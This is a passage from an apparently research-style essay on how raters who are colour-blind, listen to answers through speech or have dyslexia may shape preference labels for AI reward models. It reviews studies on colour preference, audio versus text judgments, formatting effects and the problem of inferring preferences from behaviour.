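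Researchers who study hearing have the same problem. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Best Practices for Applying Speech Foundation Models*, note that datasets from hearing-impaired people often have fewer than 30 listeners, and that networks trained on them from scratch tend to overfit to those listeners. According to Zezario, models trained on particular people's audiograms may also struggle with new listeners, and the latest Clarity dataset has switched to broad severity levels instead. A coarser z loses detail about each person but gives the model more examples of each value.

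### Few datasets say who rated what

A developer who wants to condition a reward model on the rater will find little public data to use. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried to compare groups of raters on the same items in four well-known preference datasets, but only MultiPref and the human votes from MT-Bench allowed it. PRISM records who gave each score but assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without rater identities.

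MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowd workers and two experts. Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners. Some of this may be ordinary noise, since Jha gives no comparable figure for two pairs of crowd workers. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and outside experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

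Even so, both groups in each dataset ranked six AI models in the same order. Jha calculates that with ten models there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so the choice of raters could affect it even when the ranking stays the same. Jha did not train a reward model, but tested three AI judges. All three agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who replaces human labels with an AI judge's may be adopting one group's z without knowing it.

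These groups differ in expertise rather than perception. For colour-blind raters, a dataset would need rater identities, several labels per item, and either colour-vision test results or a record of how each rater received the output. Each of these also makes the raters easier to identify.

### A setting instead of a diagnosis

Disability status is sensitive information. Xu and Jurgens list invasion of privacy and misrepresentation among the risks of collecting data about people's identities. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts health data in a special category that organisations may use only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. In the United States, employers covered by the Americans with Disabilities Act generally can't ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. A dataset that describes a rater as blind, 34 and living in a small town may identify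 that person even if it omits their name.

A hidden variable has the same problem. In the example above, the model assigned a 95% probability to a user being blind after only ten choices, though the user had never said so. A developer who stores that user's z is storing a guess about a disability, and the user can't easily see or correct the guess.

Developers can avoid much of this by conditioning the reward model on how a person wants to receive an answer. A user who turns on "read aloud" may be blind, dyslexic or driving, so the setting doesn't reveal anything about their eyesight. It also describes the need more accurately than a diagnosis, because a blind person who reads braille may want something else. Other settings could be "do not rely on colour" or "short sentences". In training, each label would include the setting under which the rater judged the output, and one rater could judge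 under several. If people who share a setting still differ, the developer can add a small adjustment for each person and shrink it towards the average for that setting.

Settings have drawbacks as well. Users have to find them, and someone who doesn't know he is colour-blind has no reason to turn on "do not rely on colour". He might be better off if the model followed that rule for everybody, which would be little inconvenience to other users. A developer should also confirm that a setting changes which outputs people prefer, because each extra value of z splits the labels into smaller groups.

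How the developer defines the setting also affects what the model learns from raters' mistakes. If z stands for "colour-blind", a reward model fitted to colour-blind raters' guesses gives the red tomato and the green one the same score. Training on that reward does not push a language model to get the colour right for a colour-blind user, even though the user may be sending the picture to someone else. If z instead stands for "do not rely on colour", raters with ordinary colour vision can still mark the green tomato as wrong, while colour-blind raters judge whether the picture makes sense to them without the colour.

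## Does colour vision change which image wins?

A setting such as "do not rely on colour" is worth adding only if it changes which outputs people prefer. LIVE, the laboratory that keeps colour-blind raters in its pool, expects them to change its results very little. A small group can seldom outvote a majority, but its members can still prefer different images. Whether colour-blind raters do depends on how severe their deficiency is and what the image is for.

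### What a red-green deficiency changes

The eye normally has three types of cone cell, most sensitive to long, medium or short wavelengths of light. Dichromats have only two. Protanopes lack the long-wavelength cones and deuteranopes lack the medium-wavelength ones, and both groups lose most of their ability to tell red from green. *Colorimetry and Dichromatic Vision* (Moreira, Álvaro et al., 2018) describes a test of this loss in which a person compares a yellow light with a mixture of red and green light. Once the brightness is right, a red-green dichromat will accept any mixture as a match, even one that is nearly all red or nearly all green. Red-green dichromats can still easily tell yellow from blue.

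About 2% of men are red-green dichromats. Most other colour-blind men have all three types of cone, but one type responds to the wrong part of the spectrum, so they see red-green differences more weakly. Some barely notice, while others are close to dichromats. Treating everyone with a deficiency as a guesser is therefore a worst case. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, dichromats make up about 1% of raters. If only they guess, the score gap between the two images that differ only in colour shrinks by 2% instead of 8%.

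Even dichromats can mostly make some red-green distinctions when the coloured area spans more than three degrees of their view, about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Moreira and colleagues compared two models of how protanopes use the word "green". The model that included this residual ability explained 96% of the variation, compared with 56% for the model that left it out. Dichromats are therefore likely to have more trouble with a thin red line in a chart than with a large red tomato.

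### Plain patches of colour

The clearest evidence that dichromats have different tastes comes from an experiment by Álvaro and colleagues, which Medical Xpress covered in *How does color blindness affect color preferences?* (2015). They recruited 32 male dichromats and 32 people with typical colour vision (15 of them men). Everyone rated how much they liked plain colours, including saturated, light and dark versions of eight hues, from 1 to 10.

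People with typical vision liked blue most and yellow-green least. Dichromats liked yellow most, and their preference for blue was much weaker. The protanopes differed more from typical raters than the deuteranopes did. The dichromats' pattern was reliable and followed what they could see, so their ratings were not guesses. A colour's yellow-blue contrast with the background explained 61% of the variation in the protanopes' average ratings, and 88% for light colours.

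The participants also named the colours aloud. Dichromats and men with typical vision preferred the colours they named quickly and accurately, but women did not. The researchers connect this with a theory that people like things that are easy to process. If they are right, the effort of perceiving an image can affect how much a rater likes it, even if the rater can see everything in it. But the experiment shows only a correlation, and people may instead be quicker to name colours they like.

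*Perception of color emotions for single colors in red-green defective observers* (Sato and Inoue, 2016) found a smaller difference. Thirteen colour-deficient men, 13 men with typical vision and 10 women with typical vision rated 32 colours on six scales: clean–dirty, fresh–stale, soft–hard, like–dislike, cool–warm and light–heavy. The paper concludes that colour-deficient people have different preferences, but every significant difference in liking involved the women. They liked cyan more than the colour-deficient men did, and liked saturated purple less than either group of men did. Nearly all colour-blind people are men, so comparing them with a mixed-sex group can make a sex difference look like an effect of colour vision.

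With 13 men in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about one standard deviation. Only three of the colour-deficient men were dichromats, which may be why Sato and Inoue found no special liking for yellow. The Japanese participants with typical vision also liked saturated yellow and orange about as much as blue, so there was less of a difference between the groups to detect. Ease of naming a colour was not significantly linked to liking it in any group.

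The colour-deficient men did differ from both other groups on cleanliness, rating dark orange as less dirty and saturated cyan as less clean. Their names for cyan suggest why. They called the saturated version green half the time and grey 15% of the time, while the other participants called it blue 89% of the time.

The colour-deficient men were not careless, however. When everyone rated the colours again at least two hours later, the correlation between the two sets of liking scores was 0.75 for the colour-deficient men, 0.64 for the other men and 0.80 for the women. A developer using a general consistency check would have had no reason to remove the colour-deficient men.

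### Whole pictures

People who like yellow patches do not necessarily prefer yellow in pictures, which also have a subject, a composition and patterns of light and dark. The closest test with whole pictures found little effect of colour vision. In *Influence of colour vision on attention to, and impression of, complex aesthetic images*, Hiramatsu, Takashima and colleagues (2023) showed people 24 paintings for 30 seconds each and asked them to rate each one on 23 scales, including dislike–like and ugly–beautiful. The 54 people in the analysis included about ten dichromats and a few people with milder deficiencies, who saw the original paintings. The rest had typical vision; about 20 of them saw the originals, and about 20 saw versions that software had recoloured to imitate deuteranopia.

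Hiramatsu and colleagues summarised each person's ratings with three numbers. The dichromats did not differ significantly from people with typical vision on any of them. People with typical vision who saw the recoloured paintings differed from both groups on one number, mainly because they found the paintings less colourful. The researchers suggest that people judge colourfulness against the range of colours they are used to, so a lifelong dichromat does not see a painting as lacking colour.

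This weakly supports LIVE's expectation. Nobody had to choose between two pictures, liking was only one of the 23 scales, and a three-number summary can miss a difference that affects a few paintings. The researchers did find differences when they analysed a few paintings separately, although they chose those paintings after seeing the data.

Viewing time may matter too. Hiramatsu and colleagues tracked where people looked, and for some paintings the groups differed most clearly in the first five seconds. In one painting, people with typical vision looked at dark red areas near the bottom, while dichromats looked at a light area in the upper left. The researchers think impressions might differ more after a shorter look. Raters who are paid per task may look at an image for less than 30 seconds.

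Colour-deficient people also differ among themselves. Ayama, Ohkoba and colleagues (2020), in *Color image evaluation of congenital red-green color deficient and normal color vision observers*, varied the strength of the colours in pictures of scenery, food and graphs. All groups rated how pale or deep the colours were similarly. On other scales, such as unnatural–natural, ratings generally varied more among the colour-deficient observers than among the others. A reward model with a single value for "colour-blind" might therefore predict many of their judgements badly.

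*Preference for color-enhanced images assessed by color deficiencies* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence that colour can change which version of a picture colour-deficient people favour. The study included nine people with missing or altered long-wavelength cones (protans), nine with missing or altered medium-wavelength cones (deutans), and six with typical vision. The researchers exaggerated the differences between colours that protans confuse, colours that deutans confuse, or a mixture of the two. Both colour-deficient groups rated the enhanced pictures higher.

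Surprisingly, protans did best with the enhancement based on deutans' confusions, while deutans slightly favoured the other two enhancements. This is probably because people gain little from a bigger difference between colours they can't tell apart, but can see a change made along the other group's confusion line. However, Chen and colleagues designed these changes to help colour-deficient people, and two ordinary outputs from an image model may not differ along these lines.

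### Charts, maps and interfaces

A chart can lose its meaning when it loses its red-green contrast, while a painting still has a subject. Stevens and colleagues judged 12.8% of their *eLife* figures hard for deuteranopes to interpret. They were assessing whether a reader could get the message, not whether the figure was attractive.

Their results also show that red and green together are a poor predictor of a problematic figure. Of the 3,865 figures they judged clearly acceptable, 2,348 combined green with red or orange. In 99.3% of these, the shades contrasted enough for a deuteranope to interpret the figure. Distance between the colours helped in 54.2%, and labels inside the figure helped in 48.4%. In the phone-plan chart, writing each plan's name beside its line would remove most of the problem. In a second sample, from the wider PubMed Central archive, only 5.2% of figures were problematic,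 partly because far more were in greyscale.

In about 24% of randomly chosen pairs of the *eLife* figures, at least one figure would be problematic. This suggests that developers who collect labels on charts should expect to meet the problem often. It is not an estimate of how many preference labels would change, because two charts made for the same request tend to share their colours, and a chart that is hard to read can still win.

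Finding the affected charts automatically is harder. Stevens and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. Given one problematic and one acceptable figure from *eLife*, it would rank the problematic one as worse 89% of the time. For figures from PubMed Central, the rate fell to 78%.

In *Accessibility for Color Vision Deficiencies*, Angerbauer, Rodrigues and colleagues paid 200 crowd workers to look for problems in 1,500 figures from visualisation research, which software had recoloured to simulate four colour vision deficiencies. The workers rated about 60% of the figures accessible, but noticed at least one problem in most of them. The researchers conclude that such problems are subjective and hard to detect.

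Both studies of figures relied on simulations, which can be wrong. Moreira and colleagues ran the same painting through two popular programs that imitate deuteranopia, Vischeck and Coblis. Coblis turned the whites pink and Vischeck did not, so at least one was inaccurate. Angerbauer and colleagues used Coblis, though for milder deficiencies. A simulation may still be good enough to show a designer that two lines will look alike, but the experiment with paintings suggests it poorly predicts how much a colour-blind person will like the result.

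### What image-preference studies record

No published study appears to have compared how colour-blind and other raters choose between pairs of AI-generated images. Existing preference data can't easily provide this comparison unless they record which raters are colour-blind.

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers each judge at least 30 pairs of generated images on overall quality and on six separate qualities, such as style and anatomical accuracy. The paper compares some of these ratings with those of college students to check whether AI researchers have unusual tastes, but its main text does not mention colour vision. A group of that size probably included someone with a colour vision deficiency. Only one person judged each pair, so no one else rated the pairs that went to a colour-blind rater.

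*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images, each with satisfaction scores from nine people. The researchers averaged the scores, which would hide one colour-blind person's disagreement. They also had AI models check each image against its description, with questions such as what colour a backpack is. In a further test, people compared pairs of images and could say they were unsure, which they did for about half of the overall judgements. The main text does not mention testing or recording colour vision, so it does not show whether colour-blind raters said they were unsure more often.

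The researchers may have tested raters' colour vision, but neither paper mentions a test, so a reader can't use either one to decide whether colour-blind raters matter.

### An experiment to settle the question

The experiment would need pairs of generated images, including ordinary scenes, scenes whose description names a colour, charts and maps, and interface designs. Each pair would be shown in its original colours, in a simulation of red-green dichromacy, and in greyscale. Men with dichromacy, milder deficiencies or typical colour vision would judge all three versions. Comparing only men avoids the problem in Sato and Inoue's results, and women could form a further group.

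The researchers should measure the type and severity of each man's colour deficiency with both dotted plates and an anomaloscope, which mixes red and green light to match yellow. They should keep the images the same size for everyone, since dichromats see red-green differences better in large areas. The three versions of a pair should appear in different sessions, in random order, so that people do not repeat a choice they remember. Everyone should judge some pairs twice and have an "unsure" button.

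| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Dichromats and men with typical vision choose alike in the original colours | Colour vision matters little for this kind of image |
| The groups differ, and dichromats often answer "unsure" or change their answers | Dichromats can't see what decides the choice |
| The groups differ, and dichromats repeat their answers | Dichromats have a different preference |
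| Dichromats choose differently in the original and simulated versions | The simulation is probably inaccurate |
| Dichromats change their choices only in greyscale | Yellow-blue contrast affects their choices, as it did with plain colours |

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. If men with typical vision pick the correct chart 73% of the time and dichromats guess, about 70 labels from each group would detect the difference 80% of the time. Showing that colour vision hardly matters for ordinary scenes takes many more labels. If 30 men in each group judged 60 pairs each, the difference in how often the two groups choose the usual winner would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more because each person's answers are related. Researchers would have to test about 1,500 randomly chosen men to find 30 dichromats,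 so they would need to advertise for them instead.

A developer who can't recruit dichromats could run part of the experiment with raters who have normal colour vision. They would judge each pair in its original form and in a version that simulates dichromatic vision, and judge some originals twice to measure how often their choices change on repetition. If removing red-green differences changes no more choices than repetition does, those differences rarely decide which image wins for these raters, and colour-blind raters are probably missing little that affects the choice. But this test would not detect a dichromat's liking for yellow.

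## Does hearing an answer, or reading it slowly, change which answer wins?

One study directly compares the choices of raters who heard answers with those of raters who read them, but there is no similar comparison for colour vision. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group read pairs of chatbot answers while another group listened to the same pairs. The two groups picked the same winner for 53 of 100 pairs, about as often as expected by chance. Hearing probably changes some winners, but that figure is weaker evidence than it seems, and the study did not set out to recruit screen reader users.

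### The same words, read or heard

The researchers drew 100 exchanges from PRISM, excluding conversations meant to be controversial. In a quarter of the exchanges, the two answers differed in length by at least 449 characters. A speech program turned every answer into audio in one clear, neutral voice.

The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to read or listen to the answers. Everyone read the earlier part of the conversation on screen. They then read or heard the two answers in turn, scored each from 1 to 100 on a slider that showed no numbers, and chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to play each answer to the end before they could replay it. Twelve people failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer, which left 94. Most rated 20 pairs, so each answer received about nine ratings as text and nine as audio.

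Listeners took 136 seconds per pair, compared with 79 for readers, but the two groups found the task equally difficult. When listeners chose a winner, their scores for the two answers differed by 28 points on average, compared with 42 for readers. If a developer turned these scores into labels and counted any gap of 20 points or less as a tie, about half of the winners that listeners chose would become ties. Fewer of the readers' winners would, since their median gap was 34 points.

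Longer answers scored higher in both groups, but length mattered less to listeners. An answer one standard deviation longer gained 4.9 points from readers and 3.5 from listeners. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether people read or heard the answers. A screen reader always presents answers in sequence, so blind raters may favour the second one when sighted raters using the same page do not. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one model overall, but the bias still adds noise to each blind rater's labels.

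Having to remember the first answer also matters. Bocconi University's *When voice guides our choice* describes studies with more than 4,000 people and reports that the difference between speech and text matters most when people compare options. In 23% of trials in Broukhim and colleagues' study, listeners went back to the first answer after hearing the second.

### How often two panels should agree

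Two panels of readers would not agree on every pair either, so the 53% means little until we know how often they would.

The scores themselves were fairly reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score from nine people had a reliability of 0.74 for reading and 0.81 for listening. But these figures describe scores for single answers, and choosing a winner depends on the difference between two. Answers to the same question are often both good or both bad, which leaves a small difference that is hard to measure. If R is the reliability of the scores and c is the correlation between the scores of paired answers, the reliability of the difference is

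(R − c) / (1 − c)

If c is 0.5, then with R at 0.74 the difference has a reliability of only 0.48. If the differences follow a bell curve, two panels of readers would choose the same winner for about 66% of pairs. With c at 0.6, they would agree on about 61%.

Broukhim and colleagues don't report the actual value for the full set of 100 pairs, but an appendix gives a related one for 30 pairs from a follow-up experiment. They repeatedly split each panel at random and compared the winners chosen by the two halves. The halves agreed on 54% of pairs for the reading panel and 56% for the listening panel. Full panels should agree more often, perhaps on 58% and 61% by the same bell-curve calculation.

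The researchers count agreement between two conditions as evidence of different winners only if it falls below the range of the split-half results. For readers, that range is 43% to 67%, so agreement of 53% is well inside it. But people's ratings were less reliable on those 30 pairs than on the whole set, so the ceiling for all 100 pairs is probably higher.

The ratings are public, so anyone could run the same check on all 100 pairs, but that would be too few for a firm answer. Telling 53% apart from a ceiling of 60% would take about 800 pairs. The researchers have released recordings for 3,113 conversations, which could be used for a larger study.

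The sizes of the gaps are better evidence that hearing matters. Broukhim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to every rater's gap between the two answers. Letting the effect of listening differ from pair to pair improved the fit far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The effect had a standard deviation of 13 points, so listening moved the typical gap by about 10 points in either direction. A shift that size can reverse a close contest but rarely a clear one, and the two panels did agree more often when both had a strong preference.

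The winner also changed on 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the other 60. Noise alone can't push the true rate above 50%, because two panels with the same underlying preferences should agree at least half the time. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of 27 or more changes in 40 prompts would be about 2%. This result is only suggestive, because 100 prompts can be divided in many ways and one division may stand out by luck.

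The listeners had read the conversation before hearing the answers, and switching from reading to listening may have made it harder to connect the answers to the conversation. A blind rater would normally hear both. In a follow-up, 45 people heard both, and an answer's length then had almost no effect on its score.

### What listeners mark down

The largest reversal came from a request for "an interesting fact about fishes". One answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers scored the three-fact answer at 82 and the one-fact answer at 48, while listeners scored them at 58 and 91. One listener complained that the longer answer "went off course".

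In another pair, one answer recommended something to watch and then ran on into invented dialogue. Readers scored it 68 and the other answer 66, while listeners scored it 34 and the other answer 75. A reader can skip the extra text, but these listeners had to listen to all of it.

Listeners can also miss faults. When asked for a six-month wrestling story, one model wrote a richer plot that broke off partway through and crowned the champion three months too early. Readers marked it down but listeners preferred it, possibly because the structure of a 72-second narration is hard to check by ear. These three examples had the biggest differences among the 100 pairs, so they illustrate how hearing can change which answer wins, but not how often it does.

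An earlier paper, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024), also found that listeners disliked overlong answers. People judged GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts, sometimes as text and sometimes as speech. Scores for relevance, helpfulness and accuracy were about the same in both forms. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for suitable length fell from 1.70 for text to 1.44 for speech, and the score for the right amount of information fell from 1.72 to 1.59. Ease of understanding fell slightly too. When listeners marked an answer down for its length or amount of information, it was nearly always because there was too much.

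These results conflict less than they seem to. Broukhim and colleagues' listeners still gave longer answers higher scores on average, perhaps because longer answers often contain more useful information. Cho and colleagues asked directly about length, which separates it from usefulness.

Cho and colleagues then collected 20,000 preference labels from people who had to listen to both answers in full. They trained two small language models on these labels and also gave them instructions and examples based partly on advice for radio journalists, such as using simple sentences and avoiding too many numbers. On average, listeners judged the resulting answers at least as good as the original model's in 76.2% of comparisons (the paper's introduction gives 75.3%). The gain didn't come only from brevity, since one model's best version averaged 51 words per answer, up from 45, but used sentences that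 were easier to follow.

Part of the improvement came from the instructions and examples. For both models, though, listeners preferred the version with preference training to the version without it, so the labels also helped. The researchers did not train a matching model on labels from readers, so it is unclear whether those would have worked as well.

Hearing a text instead of reading it can change how people interpret it, as well as how much they like it. In three experiments with 4,589 people, reported in *Hearing the Bad, Reading the Good*, those who listened to news that presented different sides of an issue interpreted it more simply and more negatively than those who read it. The paper attributes this to the extra mental effort of listening. That effort may be smaller for someone who listens to text all day.

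### Listening at screen reader speed

The voice in Broukhim and colleagues' main experiment spoke at 158 words a minute, including pauses, while practised screen reader users often choose 300 or more. A 400-word answer takes about two and a half minutes at 158 words a minute and 80 seconds at 300. Both listening studies also made people hear every answer to the end, so their listeners resemble voice assistant users more than they resemble blind raters at a computer.

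A follow-up gives a hint about speed. The researchers recorded the answers to 30 prompts in three more voices and played each voice to a new group of 15 to 17 people.

| How people received the answers | Words per minute | Average gap when choosing a winner | Extra points for an answer one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serena voice | 131 | 26 | 3.0 |
| Michael voice | 144 | 28 | 1.8 |
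| Heart voice (main experiment) | 158 | 29 | 4.7 |
| Chatterbox voice | 200 | 37 | 6.7 |
| Reading | not measured | 41 | 5.3 |

People who heard Chatterbox, the fastest voice, judged most like readers. The gaps between their scores were nearly as wide as readers', and answer length affected their judgments at least as much. If speed is the reason, a practised screen reader user might judge answers more like a sighted reader than these listeners did. But Chatterbox was also the most expressive voice, and Broukhim and colleagues think expressiveness is the more likely cause. The groups were also small, and the size of the gaps hardly differed among the three slower voices.

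To test the idea, screen reader users would need to judge the same pairs at their usual speed, with headings and links they can use. Some of them should also hear the answers at 158 words a minute without being able to skip. If they choose differently under the two conditions, we can infer little about screen reader users from results with ordinary listeners. The comparison would also show whether a "read aloud" setting should distinguish voice assistants from screen readers.

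### How formatting looks and how it sounds

Much of the formatting in a chatbot's answer is visual. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) measured how formatting relates to people's choices on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to about 137,000 votes, with extra terms for the differences in formatting between the two answers. Each percentage below is how much higher an answer's odds of winning are when it has one standard deviation more of a given formatting feature than its rival.

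| Feature | Rise in odds, accounting for other formatting | Rise in odds, also accounting for length and language | What a screen reader user typically hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 19.0% | 11.0% | Nothing, unless the user has asked for it |
| Headings | 9.1% | 6.8% | The word "heading" and its level |
| Lists | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) | That a list is starting, and how many items it has |
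| Emoji | 3.5% | 3.3% | The name of each emoji |
| Tables | not measured | not measured | Each cell, with its column name if the markup is correct |

These effects are modest. An 11% rise in the odds means the bolder answer wins an otherwise even contest 52.6% of the time. They still matter across many votes, and adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places in the ranking.

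Bold is the feature most strongly linked to winning and the one a screen reader user is least likely to notice. If the phone-plan answer wins sighted votes partly because its prices are in bold, a blind rater will not share that reason, and she may judge the content more evenly. Emoji burden the listener more than the sighted reader, who loses no time to a rocket before each plan's name, while the listener hears "rocket" three times.

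The votes don't show whether bold text itself persuades people, because bold, headings, lists and length tend to occur together, and a model that uses bold well may also organise its answers well. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks, they found no sign that it measured ability better than the unadjusted one.

Experiments can separate formatting from content more cleanly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, changing one feature and keeping the rest much the same. For example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise became a numbered list. Reward models and AI judges preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People mostly preferred the lists too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. In the labels used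 to train the reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

The same experiments found that models favoured padded answers more than people did. Human labels don't always show much preference for length. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

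Many researchers treat a liking for such features as a fault to remove. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets biases including length, bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a test with about 71,600 preference pairs, in which false labels favouring a bold or list version of an answer were added, equal to about 2% of the training pairs. Filtering out suspect pairs removed only part of the resulting bias and made the reward model substantially worse on the benchmark RewardBench. Two other methods brought the model's preference for formatting close to 50% without that drop in performance.

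For screen reader users, however, an even split would be the wrong target for some features. Properly marked headings let a listener jump to the plan she wants, and with a marked list she can hear how many plans there are. If two answers contain the same words, she has a good reason to prefer the one with this markup. Training the reward model to ignore all formatting would make it ignore these benefits along with the appeal of bold text. It would be better to treat each feature separately and check how it sounds.

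Cho and colleagues told their models to avoid lists because a voice assistant can't speak a bullet point. But a screen reader can announce a list, so a developer who applied their labels to everyone who listens to answers would take useful structure away from blind users.

### Dense text and readers with dyslexia

People with dyslexia also have reasons to want visible structure. For *Beyond Simplification*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 adults who reported dyslexia-related reading difficulties and consulted five specialists. The adults understood the ideas in difficult texts but needed more time to decode dense passages, and crowded pages tired them. They found over-simplified text patronising. The specialists warned that changing a text's meaning could do more harm than leaving it difficult.

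Yu and colleagues built a system called DFT-GEN around these findings. It first marks names, numbers, quotations and instructions that must be kept, then uses a language model to rewrite the sentences around them. A separate program with fixed rules breaks up long blocks, adds space, puts each question on its own line and limits bold text. Another step checks for lost or added information, and the system flags anything that keeps failing so that a person can review it.

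The researchers then tested six versions of two exam-style texts with dyslexic adults. Twenty people read each version of each text, answered questions about it, and rated their effort and their willingness to use that version on seven-point scales. The figures below are averages for the two texts.

| Version | Reading time (seconds) | Correct answers | Effort | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
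| Original | 293 | 69% | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Same words, better layout | 267 | 84% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Rewritten with one detailed prompt | 239 | 85% | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Older simplification software | 68 | 20% | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Commercial dyslexia tool | 94 | 60% | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| DFT-GEN | 168 | 95% | 1.3 | 6.9 |

The second row is the most useful for preference labels. Changing only the layout raised correct answers from 69% to 84% and lowered effort by almost two points. A rater with dyslexia who marks down a dense answer may therefore be objecting to its layout rather than its words.

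The commercial tool's results are more worrying because readers were more willing to use its version than the one with better layout, although they answered far fewer questions correctly. A short text feels easy, and someone who has only that text can't tell what it leaves out. A rater comparing two answers would have both, but might not read enough of the longer one to notice what the shorter one lacks. Training on such labels could teach a model to drop information that these readers need. DFT-GEN did best on both effort and correct answers, so the two goals need not conflict.

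This small pilot of the researchers' own system used only two texts, and its readers did not compare chatbot answers. But they do have the relevant kind of difficulty, so the pilot is closer to the case of dyslexic raters than the listening studies are to the case of blind raters.

Other work leaves dyslexic readers out and uses a formula instead. Bhojwani, Kain and Xu (2026), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o*, had a language model summarise 2,000 news articles and rewrite each summary up to four times until it scored at least 90 for Flesch Reading Ease:

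206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Most summaries reached the target, but those that needed more attempts tended to lose more of the original meaning. In one example, a "fiscal consolidation framework" became "how the country manages its money", which is easier to read but is the kind of change that the adults in Yu and colleagues' interviews might find patronising. The formula also doesn't measure layout, so it would give the first two rows of the table the same score. Bhojwani and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not show that a text suits people with dyslexia, and they call for tests with dyslexic readers.

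### Reading time and the quality of a label

Very fast work is sometimes a sign of carelessness, as developers often assume. In one of Broukhim and colleagues' follow-ups, 22 people heard both the conversation and the answers in a single voice. Ten of them gave nearly the same score to everything. When the researchers split the group by time spent per pair, they found no detectable difference between the faster half's scores for good and bad answers. The slower half behaved like the listeners in the main experiment.

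The researchers made this comparison after noticing the problem, and a similar group that heard two voices included only two such people. Everyone in the comparison also received the answers in the same way and at the same speed, and couldn't skip ahead, so the comparison can't justify a speed filter for screen reader users.

Raters can work faster without taking less care. During the main experiment, readers and listeners both sped up with practice, and their average scores stayed steady. This doesn't prove that the labels stayed accurate, but it gives no sign that people had stopped trying.

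In Yu and colleagues' pilot, reading time depended heavily on the text. People finished the older software's version in 68 seconds but answered only 20% of the questions correctly, because the software had removed much of the information they needed. Similar readers spent nearly five minutes on the original and answered 69% correctly. A developer who judged these raters by time alone would be measuring the effect of the text as much as differences between raters.

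A fairer check compares each rater with people who use the same format, or with that rater's own usual speed on texts of similar length. Paying a fixed amount per pair also penalizes listeners and slow readers. Broukhim and colleagues paid by the hour, but if they had paid per pair, listeners would have earned only 58% as much per hour as readers.

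## Is a divergent label an error or a preference?

Suppose two men each judge twenty pairs of tomato images, and each picks the red tomato ten times. One is colour-blind and would pick the red one every time if he could tell which it was. The other can tell the colours apart but doesn't care which he gets. The developer can't distinguish the two men by their labels, but should set aside the colour-blind man's labels as guesses and treat the other man's as evidence that colour matters little to some people.

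Suppose a rater's chance of picking the red tomato is σ(w × d), where w is how much he cares about the colour and d is how much of the difference he perceives. From his labels we can estimate only the product, not w and d separately. He picks red half the time if he cares about the colour but can't see the difference (w = 1, d = 0), or if he sees the full difference but doesn't care (w = 0, d = 1). A rater with a mild colour vision deficiency who sees half the difference but cares twice as much as most people (w = 2, d = 0.5) picks red 73% of the time, the same as a typical rater (w = 1, d = 1).

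### Why more labels do not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour for every reward function.

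A blind woman might reject "click the green button" every time. The natural explanation is that she wants instructions she can use and chooses accordingly. But her labels fit equally well if she wants nothing in particular and rejects the phrase out of habit, or if she likes the phrase and always picks the answer she likes less. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Acting on the wrong explanation can also serve her badly. Whatever a system does without knowing what a person wants, there is some set of wants for which its result falls short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst choice would.

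Developers have good reason not to rely on simplicity to choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and found that the strange explanations are short. Given a record of the woman's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to specify that she wants whatever she did, or to reverse both her wants and her way of choosing. A realistic explanation also has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are, so it is probably longer. That last step is argued rather than proved, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language.

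People often agree about what someone else wants or whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and think a machine needs some too. Methods for learning from preference labels already make them, though not always openly. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap in quality between two outputs grows. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* reverses the labels of raters who seem to prefer worse outputs, which assumes that most raters are right.

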